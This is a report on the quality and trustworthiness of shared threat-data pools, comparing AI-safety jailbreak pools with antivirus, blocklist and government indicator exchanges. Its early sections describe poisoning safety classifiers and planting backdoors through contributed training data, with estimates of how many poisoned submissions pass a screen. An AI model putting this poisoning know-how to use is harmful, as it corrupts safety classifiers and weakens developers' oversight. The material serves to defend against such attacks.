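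Losing 376 clean items may hardly matter if the pool holds thousands of similar ones, but it matters much more if the rarest items are the most valuable. If 20 of the clean submissions showed a new kind of jailbreak, the screen would reject about one of them at its average rate. But it might reject unfamiliar material more often. If it rejected six, the overall rejection rate for clean items would rise only from 3.80% to 3.85%, which the operator would be unlikely to notice. The test doesn't show how likely this is, because all 300 clean jailbreaks came from one known attack method.

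A person could review the rejected items before the operator discards them. At ten minutes each, reviewing 466 items would take about 78 hours, compared with nearly 1,700 hours for all 10,000. The operator would have to keep rejected items in a separate store, although the agencies advise against storing suspicious data at all. Following that advice strictly could mean deleting the only copy of a new attack.

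Automatic repair is a poor alternative to human review. In the test by Huang and colleagues, the screen also tried to remove the hidden instructions from each poisoned submission it caught. It deleted the entire text in 35% of these cases and left traces of the instructions in another 56%.

### When harm depends on a fixed count

The same screen gives less protection in a larger pool if an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned items. The next table assumes that 1% of submissions are poisoned and that the error rates stay the same.

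| Submissions | Clean items rejected | Poisoned items that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 376 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 3,762 | 103 |
| 1,000,000 | 37,620 | 1,030 |

After screening, about 0.1% of each pool is poisoned. If the damage depends on that share, the three pools are equally safe. But if an attack takes about 250 items, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, only the largest pool is at risk, even though its screen works as well as the others and rejects the same share of honest contributors' submissions.

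Regardless of the pool's size, an attacker would have to submit about 2,400 items to get 250 past the screen, or about 1,040 if they were all of the type the screen missed most often.

Some attacks need far fewer submissions because developers turn each one into several training examples. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the developer's system generated an average of about 3.3 examples from each jailbreak, so 18 poisoned submissions were enough to supply 1% of a training set of 6,000. At the average miss rate, an attacker would need to submit about 175 to get 18 through. Huang and colleagues did not test whether 18 would also work in a larger training set.

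The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues' results, which appeared later the same year, suggest that this does little against a backdoor. It may work better to generate the training examples with a model built to ignore hidden instructions. When Huang and colleagues did this, the share of harmless legal questions that the classifier wrongly flagged fell from 98% to zero. They note that other researchers have broken this defence with adaptive attacks. The defence also doesn't stop a contributor who can add poisoned training examples directly.

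### Testing the screen with known items

An operator can measure its error rates by mixing in seeded items, which are submissions whose correct answers it already knows. The staff and software that check submissions shouldn't be able to tell which items are seeded, or they may check those more carefully. If the checks miss about 10% of poisoned items, measuring that rate to within two percentage points takes about 900 seeded poisoned items. The operator must remove them all before anyone trains on the pool.

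Seeded items measure performance only on problems the operator has thought to include. Maple and colleagues similarly used their 859 labelled responses to choose between automated judges. The set came from only 15 original prompts and had no examples of two attacks they later added to the benchmark, so a judge could do well on the set and still fail on either of those attacks.

### Quarantine and limits on each source

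Holding submissions for a set period before releasing them gives people time to find problems. Carlini and colleagues studied this for Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its articles twice a month. It copies them in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article shortly before its turn. Editors may soon reverse the change, but the published copy keeps it. The researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the English articles. They did not account for defences such as limits on how fast one person can edit.

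One proposed defense is to hold each copy back and then apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Extending the hold from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. This depends on people reviewing the content, so pages with few active editors would gain less, as would a jailbreak pool whose quarantined items nobody examines.

Quarantine also delays urgent warnings. If the firm has found a jailbreak that criminals are already using, a developer needs to know at once. The operator could warn the developer immediately but keep the prompt out of the training data until the checks are complete. The checks matter more for training data because a poisoned example could leave a lasting fault in a model, whereas a false warning would only waste some of the developer's time.

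Limiting each source's weight reduces the damage that one dishonest contributor can do. For training data, the operator should apply the limit to the number of examples that exist after any automatic expansion. Otherwise, a contributor that stays within a limit of 20 submissions could supply about 67 training examples.

For data from the open web, the agencies suggest the stricter rule of trusting an item only if it appears on many different sites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. In a safety pool, the same rule would exclude any new jailbreak or incident that only one contributor had seen.

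### Retraining without one source

An operator can test a source's influence by training one classifier on the whole pool and another on everything except that source's data. If the second makes fewer mistakes on a trusted test, the source may be harmful. But the difference may be due to chance, because training the same model twice can give different results, as it did in Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments. The operator would therefore have to repeat each comparison several times.

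The test also needs to cover the inputs that the poison affects. Huang and colleagues trained one classifier on data designed to make it block harmless questions about Google's Gemini. It wrongly flagged 98% of questions that named Gemini and about half of those that named two rival chatbots, but fewer than 1% of ordinary questions. A comparison using only ordinary questions would have shown almost no difference between the poisoned classifier and a clean one.

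Removing one source at a time may also miss an attacker with two accounts. If each account alone supplies enough poison to plant the backdoor, the backdoor will remain when either one is removed. Removing sources in pairs would catch this attacker, but a pool with 100 sources has 4,950 pairs to test. The operator would probably need other evidence, such as shared wording or provenance, to decide which sources to remove together.

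Even if removing the firm's data changes the classifier a lot, the firm may have been honest. If it supplied the pool's only examples of a new jailbreak, removing them would make the classifier worse at catching that jailbreak. Removing poisoned data designed to make a classifier block too much could also make it catch fewer real attacks. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to look at which answers changed.

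### Removing a bad source

If the operator discovers the firm was dishonest, deleting its prompts from the pool won't remove them from copies users have already downloaded or undo their effect on models already trained on them. The operator therefore needs to tell users which items to remove, when those items were in the pool, and what kind of fault to look for. *HackerSignal* has a documented process for takedowns and corrections, which a safety pool would also need.

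A list of file fingerprints helps users find exact copies of a file, even renamed ones. It won't help them find new examples that a developer's system generated from the firm's prompts. The agencies recommend storing each permanently modified item as a new entry with a record of the changes. If developers follow this advice, they can trace the generated examples back to the original submission, retrain without those examples, and warn anyone who has built another model on the affected one.

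The operator can delete the prompts but keep their fingerprints and a record of why it removed them. The fingerprints let it block exact copies if someone resubmits them, although changing a single letter would defeat the block. Some of the firm's prompts may have revealed real flaws. To keep that information, someone else could reproduce each flaw and write a new prompt for it.

The operator also has to find out whether the firm was responsible. If an attacker took over an employee's account, as in the Red Hat case, the firm's earlier contributions may be sound. If the provenance record has reliable dates, the operator could withdraw only what arrived after the takeover.

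## What happened in shared pools of cyber-threat data

Cyber defenders have pooled signs of attack for more than twenty years, and their records include real-world failures. VirusTotal, a pool of suspicious files, began in 2004. Anyone can send it a file and get back the verdicts of many antivirus products, as VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) explains. In return, the products' makers receive the files, which helps them catch malware that their scanners missed.

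### Harmless files that many products flagged

An antivirus company that sees ten rivals flag a file has good reason to examine it, but may be tempted to flag it without looking. *On the way to better testing*, a 2010 post on Securelist, the research blog of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, explains why this temptation was growing. Magazines ranked products by running them on up to hundreds of thousands of files, far more than testers could examine. Testers assumed many of the files were malicious because of who had supplied them or because several scanners flagged them. A product that correctly passed a harmless file could therefore lose marks if its rivals had wrongly flagged it. *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), a reply from the rival company ESET, mentions a test that counted a file as malicious once four scanners flagged it.

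A German computer magazine had earlier created a clean file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded the file to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it.

Kaspersky then repeated the test on a larger scale. It created 20 clean files, added fake detections for ten of them, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal again over the next few days. After ten days, other companies were flagging all ten of the marked files, and up to 14 companies flagged the same one.

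Later accounts of this experiment differ. In 2015, Reuters described ten harmless files and did not mention the ten that were not marked as malicious. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) credited the ten files to the German magazine, apparently merging the two tests. Kaspersky Lab (2015) confirmed in a statement that it had uploaded 20 clean samples, but did not mention that it had marked half of them as malicious. The 2010 post is the fullest account and the closest to the event.

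The experiment shows that false verdicts could spread, but not how much of the spread came from copying. Kaspersky acknowledged that aggressive heuristics, rules that flag a file for looking suspicious, had probably caused some of the detections. The ten unmarked files could have helped separate the two causes, because nobody could have copied a Kaspersky verdict on them, but the post does not report how many scanners flagged those files.

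ESET noted that several companies had flagged only one or two of the marked files. It also cited a report that at least two products later flagged a simple program built with the same software tools and settings. If the experiment caused this, some companies had turned a false verdict on a few files into a rule that also flagged other harmless programs.

A Kaspersky analyst and an ESET researcher soon agreed, in Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, that false positives could pass from one vendor to another and bias the tests that compare products.

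Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, ran a similar test without adding a false verdict of its own. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity that the company sent slightly modified clean files for testing and said they were clean. Seven products flagged them almost immediately, and a week later half of the products did. The first seven verdicts may have been ordinary mistakes, so a pool might spread an accidental error as easily as a deliberate one. But Sharov was recalling a test from more than three years earlier, and the article contains no other evidence for it.

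### Many verdicts from one opinion

A second opinion has no value if it is copied from the first. Suppose each scanner wrongly flags 2% of harmless files. If three scanners judge independently, all three will wrongly flag about 8 in every million harmless files. If two of them copy the third, all three will wrongly flag 20,000 in every million. Someone who sees only the three verdicts can't tell which error rate applies.

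The copying companies were real businesses with no wish to damage the pool, so checking their identities would not have helped. An honest majority would not have helped either, because methods that rely on one also need each honest source to supply its own evidence. If 14 of 15 verdicts are copies of the first, the median of all 15 is no more reliable than the first.

In 2016 VirusTotal changed its rules so that a company can receive other products' verdicts through the automated service only if it provides its own scanner for VirusTotal to run for the public. New scanners need certification or an independent review. The rules also forbid companies from copying verdicts without further checks, using the service to compare products, or using it deceptively to discredit a rival.

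Infosecurity Magazine's *VirusTotal Changes T&Cs to Stop Abuses* reports a claim by the security company Trend Micro that some smaller firms relied on VirusTotal's pooled data instead of their own detection files. Requiring firms to contribute a scanner in return makes it harder to take without giving, but a firm could still contribute a scanner that repeats its rivals' verdicts. An independent review would expose such a scanner only if the reviewers had checked their test files properly.

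### Doctored files and the accusation against Kaspersky

Antivirus companies also suffered a more deliberate attack. Somebody inserted malicious code into legitimate files and circulated the altered versions. Antivirus products were right to flag these, but some also flagged the originals because they looked so similar.

Microsoft's experience is the best documented. In March 2013, many customers complained that its antivirus program had quarantined harmless printer code. Dennis Batchelder, Microsoft's antimalware research director, told Reuters that he needed about six hours to find the cause. Over the following months, his team found thousands of harmless files that somebody had altered to look malicious.

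Other companies had similar trouble. Avast found many doctored network drivers, with duplicates for different languages. AVG's former technology chief said waves of bad samples had arrived about four times a year for four years, ending in early 2013. Kaspersky said that in November 2012 it had wrongly flagged files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam after an attack of this kind. Leading vendors discussed the incidents at a private meeting in Berlin in October 2013, but Kaspersky said in 2015 that it was still unclear who was responsible.

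In August 2015 Reuters reported that two anonymous former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of secretly sabotaging rivals on and off for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013. They said that staff spent weeks or months studying competitors' products to work out how to make them flag harmless files as malicious, and that the co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller companies that he thought were copying his software. The company denied the accusations.

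Named executives at competing companies described the attacks, which is good evidence that they happened. The evidence for the accusation against Kaspersky is much weaker. The two former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer incident. Avast's chief operating officer suspected skilled malware writers who wanted some fun at the industry's expense. Kaspersky announced its 2010 experiment and gave the files to journalists, so the experiment is not evidence of secret sabotage either.

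The samples in this attack really were malicious, so verifying each one would not have stopped it. The damage came from what the products learned from them. Huang and colleagues exploited the same weakness when they used working jailbreaks to make a classifier block harmless questions.

A better defence is to test new detections before releasing them. Sharov said a good antivirus company runs them against a large library of known clean files, although no library can contain every clean file. AVG said the bad samples stopped after it added special filters and improved its detection engine. Security executives told Reuters that by 2015 false positives had become much less of a problem, partly because companies were less willing to accept a competitor's verdict.

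Near-copies of a sample can mislead people too. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes an unusual rise in reports of one kind of ransomware. McAfee researchers found that somebody had used a program to make many variants of one file and that a popular sharing platform had received them within a short time. Some variants could not run, but scanners still assigned them to the same ransomware family. Anyone counting samples could have mistaken one person's activity for a wave of attacks.

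### How little threat feeds overlap

Each source of threat data seems to cover only a small part of all attacks, so companies may gain from pooling. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) summarises comparisons of free blocklists, closed industry data and expensive commercial feeds, which found that the feeds overlap very little and most entries appear in only one of them. In 2008 Moore and Clayton found that anti-phishing companies missed many sites that targeted their own customers, even though competitors had found those sites.

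Other researchers have tested whether defences catch known phishing sites. Peng and colleagues submitted phishing sites to VirusTotal and found that even its best scanners missed 30% of them. Oest and colleagues kept 55% of their phishing domains off blocklists with simple cloaking, which hides a page's real contents from automated visitors.

Low overlap can mean that feeds cover different parts of the internet, as Metcalf and Spring suggested, in which case pooling them adds a great deal. It can also mean that many entries are mistakes that other feeds rightly left out. Counting shared entries is not enough to tell these explanations apart, so somebody has to check the entries themselves.

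When feeds overlap little, using agreement between them as a test of quality also discards most of the data. Suppose two feeds each list 1,000 domains and have 50 in common. A rule that accepts only domains on both lists would keep 50 of the 1,950 distinct domains and discard 1,900. A large volunteer project adopted a stricter version of this rule in 2020.

### The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition

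Joshua Saxe, a security specialist at Sophos, founded the coalition on 19 March 2020, a week after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. It aimed to find online attacks that exploited COVID-19 and publish a free blocklist. Anybody could join its Slack workspace. The organisers asked members for their employer and job title but did not verify the answers. About 1,500 people joined in the first week, and membership passed 4,000 within three months. Bouwman and colleagues joined openly as researchers and tracked the list until 1 July.

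The coalition admitted 738 people to its group on AlienVault OTX, a free platform for sharing indicators, but only 47 submitted any, and ten people made 90% of the submissions. The founder's account, Sophos AI's *Lessons learned from building a 4000 member cybersecurity volunteer organization* (2020), refers to hundreds of volunteers submitting through the platform. The figure of 47 is more reliable because the researchers took it from the platform's records.

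Security companies, including Microsoft and Symantec, also supplied data. Most domains on the final list came from industry, and only 1.23% came from the members' AlienVault group.

At first, volunteers checked submissions by hand. On 12 April the coalition cleared the list and switched to automatic checks by VirusTotal. The system listed a domain if at least ten scanners flagged it and dropped it if fewer than four did. Volunteers were supposed to review the rest, but there were probably too few of them to keep up. Only 5.14% of the domains that members submitted through AlienVault reached the list.

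The threshold of ten scanners was high, even though VirusTotal had 84 for domains. Only 23 of them flagged more than 5% of the domains on the list, so a domain needed the agreement of nearly half the scanners that flagged many domains. This undermined the coalition's purpose, because the list missed pandemic-related attacks that the scanners had not learned to recognise and added little to what they already detected.

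Before the switch, up to 73% of the list concerned COVID-19, although the list was still short. Afterwards, the share stayed between 1.4% and 3.6%. The researchers measured this by searching the domain names for 370 pandemic-related keywords in 15 languages. Over the whole period, 1,229 of 46,832 domains (2.6%) contained a keyword, slightly below the 2.8% that contained "whatsapp". The method misses pandemic scams with ordinary names, so the true share was probably higher. When the coalition cleared the list in April, it removed 826 pandemic-related domains, and 474 of them never returned.

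In exchange, the coalition got a list with few false positives. The researchers visited 250 domains within four hours of their appearance on the list and judged three (1%) legitimate. They did the same with a COVID-19 list from the company DomainTools. That list contained more pandemic-related abuse (6%, compared with 2% on the coalition's list), but 13% of its domains were legitimate.

The 1% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because 71% of the coalition's domains were unavailable when the researchers visited. They could classify only 29 as abusive or legitimate, and three of those 29 is about 10%. They also counted doubtful cases as abusive. Google Safe Browsing, which warns browser users about dangerous sites, provides better support for the strict threshold. The more VirusTotal scanners flagged a domain, the more likely Google was to flag it too.

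Bouwman and colleagues also estimated what the threshold excluded. In a database of internet address lookups, they found about 3 million domains with pandemic-related keywords. The table shows how many of them would have qualified for the list at different thresholds.

| Scanners required | Pandemic-related domains that qualify |
|---|---|
| 10 | 610 |
| 4 | About 6,400 |
| 1 | 188,305 |

Lowering the threshold from ten to four would have let in about ten times as many domains. Lowering it to one would have let a single company decide most of the domains included, because Fortinet's scanner was the only one to flag 162,406 of the 188,305 domains. Nobody checked how many of these domains were really malicious, so the figures cannot show which threshold would have been best.

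Copying may have affected this pool too. In mid-May the scanner AegisLab WebGuard began to flag many more of the listed domains, possibly because its operator had started loading the coalition's list. A scanner that copies the list can't independently check it. The effect was probably small, since few additional scanners flagged a domain after it was listed.

### What the coalition's list added

The researchers next asked whether other defences had acted before a domain appeared on the list. They looked at Google Safe Browsing and at takedowns by registrars and registries, the organisations that sell and administer domain names.

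| | All listed domains | Pandemic-related domains |
|---|---|---|
| Number on the list | 46,832 | 1,229 |
| Another defence acted first | 58.4% | 25.1% |
| Safe Browsing flagged it at some point | 60.6% | 24.6% |
| Registrar or registry took it down* | 30.8% | 22.5% |

*As a share of the registered domains for which the researchers had records.

The list was therefore ahead of these defences on about three quarters of the pandemic-related domains, but on only 41.6% of all domains. A list limited to pandemic-related domains would have duplicated less of what others were doing, but it would also have been much smaller. Only about 920 of the roughly 19,500 domains on which the coalition was ahead contained a pandemic-related keyword.

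At least four VirusTotal scanners had flagged almost every domain on the list, so even when the list was ahead of these defences, several security companies usually knew about the domain already. Google may also have ignored some pandemic-related sites because they were scams, and Safe Browsing mainly covers phishing and malware.

Quad9, a free service that stops computers from connecting to malicious domains, provides more direct evidence that the list protected people. After adopting the list in May, Quad9 went from covering as few as 30% of the listed domains to covering almost all of them. Sophos AI reports that this led to more than 10 million blocked attempts to load malicious content.

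Bouwman and colleagues draw three lessons. First, adding members does not automatically produce better data, and having many members who don't know each other may even discourage people from sharing findings that are sensitive or that a rival could sell. Second, an open pool needs a checking process that can handle its volume of contributions. Third, existing defences adapt to new threats better than the coalition's founders expected. Of the coalition's listed domains that Safe Browsing also flagged, Safe Browsing flagged 96.3% first.

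The lesson about checking has the strongest evidence, because the list lost its focus when automatic vetting began. But vetting may not explain the whole change, since bulk data from companies also came to dominate the list after that date. The claim that existing defences adapt well is harder to reconcile with the pandemic-related domains, because those defences acted first on only a quarter of them.

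On 11 June the coalition tried to replace its filter with a Slack tool that let any member judge a submission. This could have admitted domains long before ten scanners recognised them. However, each judgement relied on one member whose skills and motives nobody had verified, whereas PhishTank, an older volunteer project, has several people check each suspected phishing site. Activity had peaked in late March, so too few volunteers remained to show whether the tool would have worked.

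### The US government's indicator exchange

The US cybersecurity agency CISA launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016 to pass indicators between government agencies, companies and foreign partners in real time. Participants join for free after signing an agreement, and others can connect through an ISAC. The exchange grew out of a 2015 law that also protects companies from liability when they share indicators. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that a stopgap keeps those protections in place only until 11 December 2026.

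The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) reviews the exchange every two years. The table uses figures from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The volumes include defensive measures, a second type of entry that describes ways to detect or stop an attack.

| Year | Participants | Items shared |
|---|---|---|
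| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation halved in 2021, but the volume of shared items fell by less than a fifth. It collapsed the next year because one federal agency, which had been sharing about 9 million items, stopped taking part. The volume recovered in 2024 mainly because one private company joined. That company supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection.

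The 2024 recovery may also look larger than it was. The company added more than 4 million items to each of the two collections, and the yearly total appears to be the sum of both, so an item added to both would be counted twice.

The company is a cybersecurity platform that passes on data from its own customers, so its items may reflect what many organisations saw. This would be the reverse of the antivirus case, where one opinion appeared under many names. Capping each contributor's share could discard most of these observations, but without a cap the exchange would depend on the platform's honesty, competence and continued membership.

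The volume of shared data is also a poor measure of its quality. In DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), participants said most indicators lacked the context they needed to act. An entry might list an internet address with no explanation of why it was dangerous or whether it still was. Some participants had shared unconfirmed reports of malware, which set off false alarms in other members' security tools. The public feed had also flagged addresses known to be safe.

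These complaints came from interviews with only eight participating organisations, so they cannot show what share of the indicators was wrong. More recent praise is based on equally weak evidence. For the 2025 report, the inspectors asked 135 participants for their views. Only ten replied, all private organisations, and they said they found the exchange useful.

CISA responded to the false alarms by improving its "allow list" of safe items that the exchange should never distribute. In March 2022 it also introduced an opinion score, which rates whether other information available to the scorer supports an indicator. The score should help recipients decide what to investigate first, but it provides no independent confirmation if the supporting information came from the original contributor.

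The inspectors also tried to verify CISA's claim that it had increased sharing by more than 162% between 2019 and 2020, but could not because the records were incomplete and contradictory. When they recommended a formal way to verify the number, CISA offered the opinion score in response. The inspectors rejected this because the score rates indicators and does not count them.

IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), a review by several inspectors general, reached the more favourable conclusion that the sharing of threat data improved in 2023 and 2024. The review covered many channels besides AIS, including email, written reports and meetings, so agencies may have shared more effectively even while their automated exchange depended on one company.

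### How far the lessons apply to AI safety data

A pool of jailbreaks could easily repeat the coalition's mistake by accepting only prompts that several existing safety classifiers flag. It would then exclude the prompts those classifiers miss, which developers need most. Testing each prompt on a model would work better, because a successful attack could then enter the pool even if no classifier recognised it.

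Copied verdicts could also be a problem, because developers who label prompts with the same language model will tend to make the same mistakes, even if they never see one another's labels. An operator can guard against this by recording how each contributor produced its labels and counting labels from the same model as one opinion.

Mistakes may be harder to notice and undo in AI safety data than in cyber-threat data. When Microsoft's product blocked printer code, customers complained and staff found the cause within hours. A backdoor in a safety classifier might cause no complaints until an attacker used it. The developer would then have to retrain the classifier, whereas the coalition could update its blocklist every ten minutes, though it rarely removed old entries.

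The biggest difference is in what makes a label correct. An analyst can often visit a suspicious domain or run a suspicious file in isolation to see what it does. This doesn't settle every case, because most of the coalition's domains were offline within hours and people disagree about whether price gouging counts as malicious. But most defenders will agree that a site that steals passwords belongs on a blocklist.

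Labels on prompts depend much more on policy than labels on cyber-threat data do. Suppose someone asks how much of a common painkiller would be dangerous. A company that makes an assistant for nurses may label the question harmless, while one that makes a companion app for teenagers may label it harmful. Both can be right under their own rules. If ten other companies agree with the second, their votes show which policy is more common, and studying the prompt further won't reveal a single correct answer.

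An operator can relabel everything under one published policy, but the result may not suit every member. It can also store each label with the policy used to assign it and the model's response, so that a developer with different rules can relabel the item. The operator can then check whether the model gave that response, much as it would check an indicator, and let each developer decide whether the response was acceptable.

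## Membership, handling rules and legal protection in threat sharing

The COVID-19 coalition let in almost anyone and relied on software to sort what they sent. Longer-established threat-sharing bodies rely more on choosing their members, restricting what members may pass on, and sometimes setting a minimum contribution. In the United States, a federal law also protects companies that share threat data, but Congress has let it lapse twice since 2025.

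### Who can join an ISAC

The first ISACs formed after a 1998 US presidential directive urged infrastructure industries to share threat data. Most serve a single industry, and applicants usually have to show that they work in it, sign a confidentiality agreement and pay a fee. These checks guard against Sybil attacks and floods of junk submissions, and staff can question or expel a member whose reports look wrong.

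In return, an ISAC gives up reports from outsiders, including independent researchers and members of the public. It can also unintentionally exclude small defenders. The Multi-State ISAC, which serves American state and local governments, was free to join while the federal government paid for it, but began charging after that funding ended in 2025. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) notes that many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security staff. A town with so few may struggle to use the data it receives, let alone contribute any.

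An ISAC usually lets members read shared data without contributing any. This free riding does little direct harm, because an indicator still works after a thousand members have copied it. It becomes harmful when members with useful data withhold it because they can read everyone else's anyway.

Sharing groups can also exclude competent defenders for political reasons unrelated to the quality of their data. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of US export restrictions, and suspended Russian and Belarusian teams in 2022.

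Members may also disagree about how closely to involve the government. TeleInfoToday (2026) reports that the older ISAC for American communications companies operates within CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. An industry representative said Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against telecom companies, had shown the need to work together "on a private-to-private basis". In May 2026 eight of the largest carriers, including AT&T and Verizon, founded a separate ISAC, according to BriefGlance's *Telecom Giants Unite, Form C2 ISAC to Fight AI-Powered Cyber Threats* (2026).

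### Small groups and traffic-light labels

Large membership bodies often contain smaller groups for sensitive material. For example, IT-ISAC, the ISAC for information technology companies, has a technical committee, special interest groups and forums for AI-related threats, according to its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*.

Keeping a group small mainly protects against leakage. If each reader had a 1% chance of leaking an item, a group of 20 would leak it about 18% of the time, and a group of 500 more than 99% of the time. But a small group sees fewer attacks, and its warnings reach everyone else late. Some groups admit a newcomer only if existing members vouch for them, which works well among people who have handled incidents together. Vouching also favours people who already have contacts, and it is still vulnerable to the collusion that Douceur described.

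The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) governs how widely recipients may share an item. FIRST maintains the standard and published the current version in 2022. The contributor picks one of the labels below, and a recipient must ask the contributor before sharing the item more widely than the label allows.

| Label | Who may see the item | Possible use in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it directly | An unfixed jailbreak discussed on a call |
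| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Working attack prompts for a developer's safety team |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | A warning to businesses that build on an affected model |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider community, but not through public channels | An attack method described without working prompts |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Advice published after a fix |

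WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026), a notice that anyone may read, has TLP:CLEAR in its title.

Labels let a cautious company share information it would otherwise keep secret. They depend on trust because the protocol does not stop a recipient from copying a red item. Under FIRST's standard, they also do not override freedom-of-information laws. TLP does not specify whether a developer may train a classifier on an amber item and then release the classifier to the public.

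The colours don't indicate whether an item is true. A restrictive label can make a mistake harder to catch, because fewer people see the item. If a company wrongly reports that a rival's model leaks passwords and marks the report red, the rival may never get the chance to correct it.

### The Cyber Threat Alliance

The Cyber Threat Alliance, founded in 2014, is a membership body for cybersecurity companies. It addresses free riding by requiring every member to supply a minimum amount of threat data. It scores submissions and gives more credit for context, such as how an attacker used a malicious file. The alliance hides victims' identities but shows members which company sent each item, so competitors can see who submits poor data.

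The COVID-19 coalition had no such minimum, and few people in its main sharing group submitted anything. The alliance also gives members credit for context, so they have a reason to supply the explanations that users of the US government's indicator exchange found missing.

A minimum score still favours companies that see a lot of attacks. Suppose a scheme gives one point for a bare internet address and five for an address with an explanation, and requires 1,000 points a week. A large antivirus company could meet the target automatically. A hospital that carefully documented three attacks would earn 15 points, even if nobody else had seen them. This is tolerable for the alliance because its members sell security products, so smaller organisations benefit indirectly as customers. An AI safety pool with the same rule would exclude most academics and nearly all members of the public.

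Members can also game the scores. A member short of points could pad its submissions with public data or plausible but useless context. A pool could award points only after somebody confirmed an item, but then the first company to find a new attack might wait longest for credit.

### What the 2015 Act protects

Even with membership rules, companies can fear that sharing will get them sued. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency CISA, was meant to reduce that fear. It covers threat indicators and defensive measures that companies share with one another or with the federal government. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) notes that the Act's liability protections extend to antitrust law.

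A company that follows the Act's procedures has a defence against lawsuits over the sharing. Before sharing, it has to remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. Data it gives the government keeps any trade-secret protection and is exempt from public-records requests. Regulators generally cannot use the data to bring an enforcement case against the company's lawful activities.

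These protections do not cover the underlying event. If hackers steal a company's customer records and the company shares the attackers' internet addresses, the customers cannot sue over the sharing but may still sue over the theft. The same limit would apply to a developer that fears product liability for harm its model caused. The Act also provides no check that an indicator is correct, so it can increase the supply of both good and bad data.

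Antitrust law matters because most useful exchanges are between competitors. The Act lets them exchange threat data for a cybersecurity purpose, but it does not excuse price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts or swapping business plans. Without the Act, companies would have to rely on a 2014 statement in which the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat data was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That suggests a modest risk of prosecution, but the statement would not bind a court hearing a private lawsuit.

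The exclusion of boycotts also matters for membership. If an industry's leading companies shut a small rival out of a valuable pool, the rival might argue that they did it to weaken a competitor. Published entry rules that apply equally to everyone would make that claim harder to win.

It is unclear how much AI safety data the Act covers. The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an unauthorised attempt to harm an information system or the data on it, and excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service. A prompt injection that steals someone's emails fits this definition well. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon fits less well, because it defeats a safeguard without necessarily harming any computer. Records of biased decisions or bad medical advice would usually fall outside the definition.

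Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover "a lot of what we need for AI". But he wants Congress to add terms for newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on a competitor's outputs without permission.

### Short renewals and their effects

The Act's original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and Congress let it lapse. *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, reports that Congress first revived the Act until 30 January 2026 and then extended it to 30 September. A law approved on 2 September moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reported in late November that the December deadline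 still stood.

The obstacle to a long renewal is mainly in the Senate. Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, will support one only if it includes an amendment to stop the government from pressuring social media companies over speech. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the annual defence bill contained a ten-year renewal but the Senate version did not. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to include the renewal.

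There is little evidence that the uncertainty has stopped existing exchanges. Daniel told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change", though the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from joining and existing ones from expanding their sharing. FDD reports that during the 2025 lapse some companies said they would keep sharing, while others would not answer. Daniel would notice if his own members stopped sharing, but it is much harder to count the companies that never joined.

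Changes at government agencies make the law's effect harder to isolate. Daniel also saw fewer alerts from CISA over the same year, which he attributed to cuts in staff and funding. The amount of shared data could therefore have fallen even with a permanent law.

### ANCHOR-CI

Companies also lost a forum for talking to the government in March 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) closed the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Since 2006, CIPAC had let officials and infrastructure companies discuss security weaknesses in private. According to FDD, oil and gas leaders then refused to give the government a working group's findings, and cancelled a spring meeting because they no longer knew what they could safely share. The 2015 Act was still in force that spring, so its protection for indicators was evidently not enough for these broader discussions.

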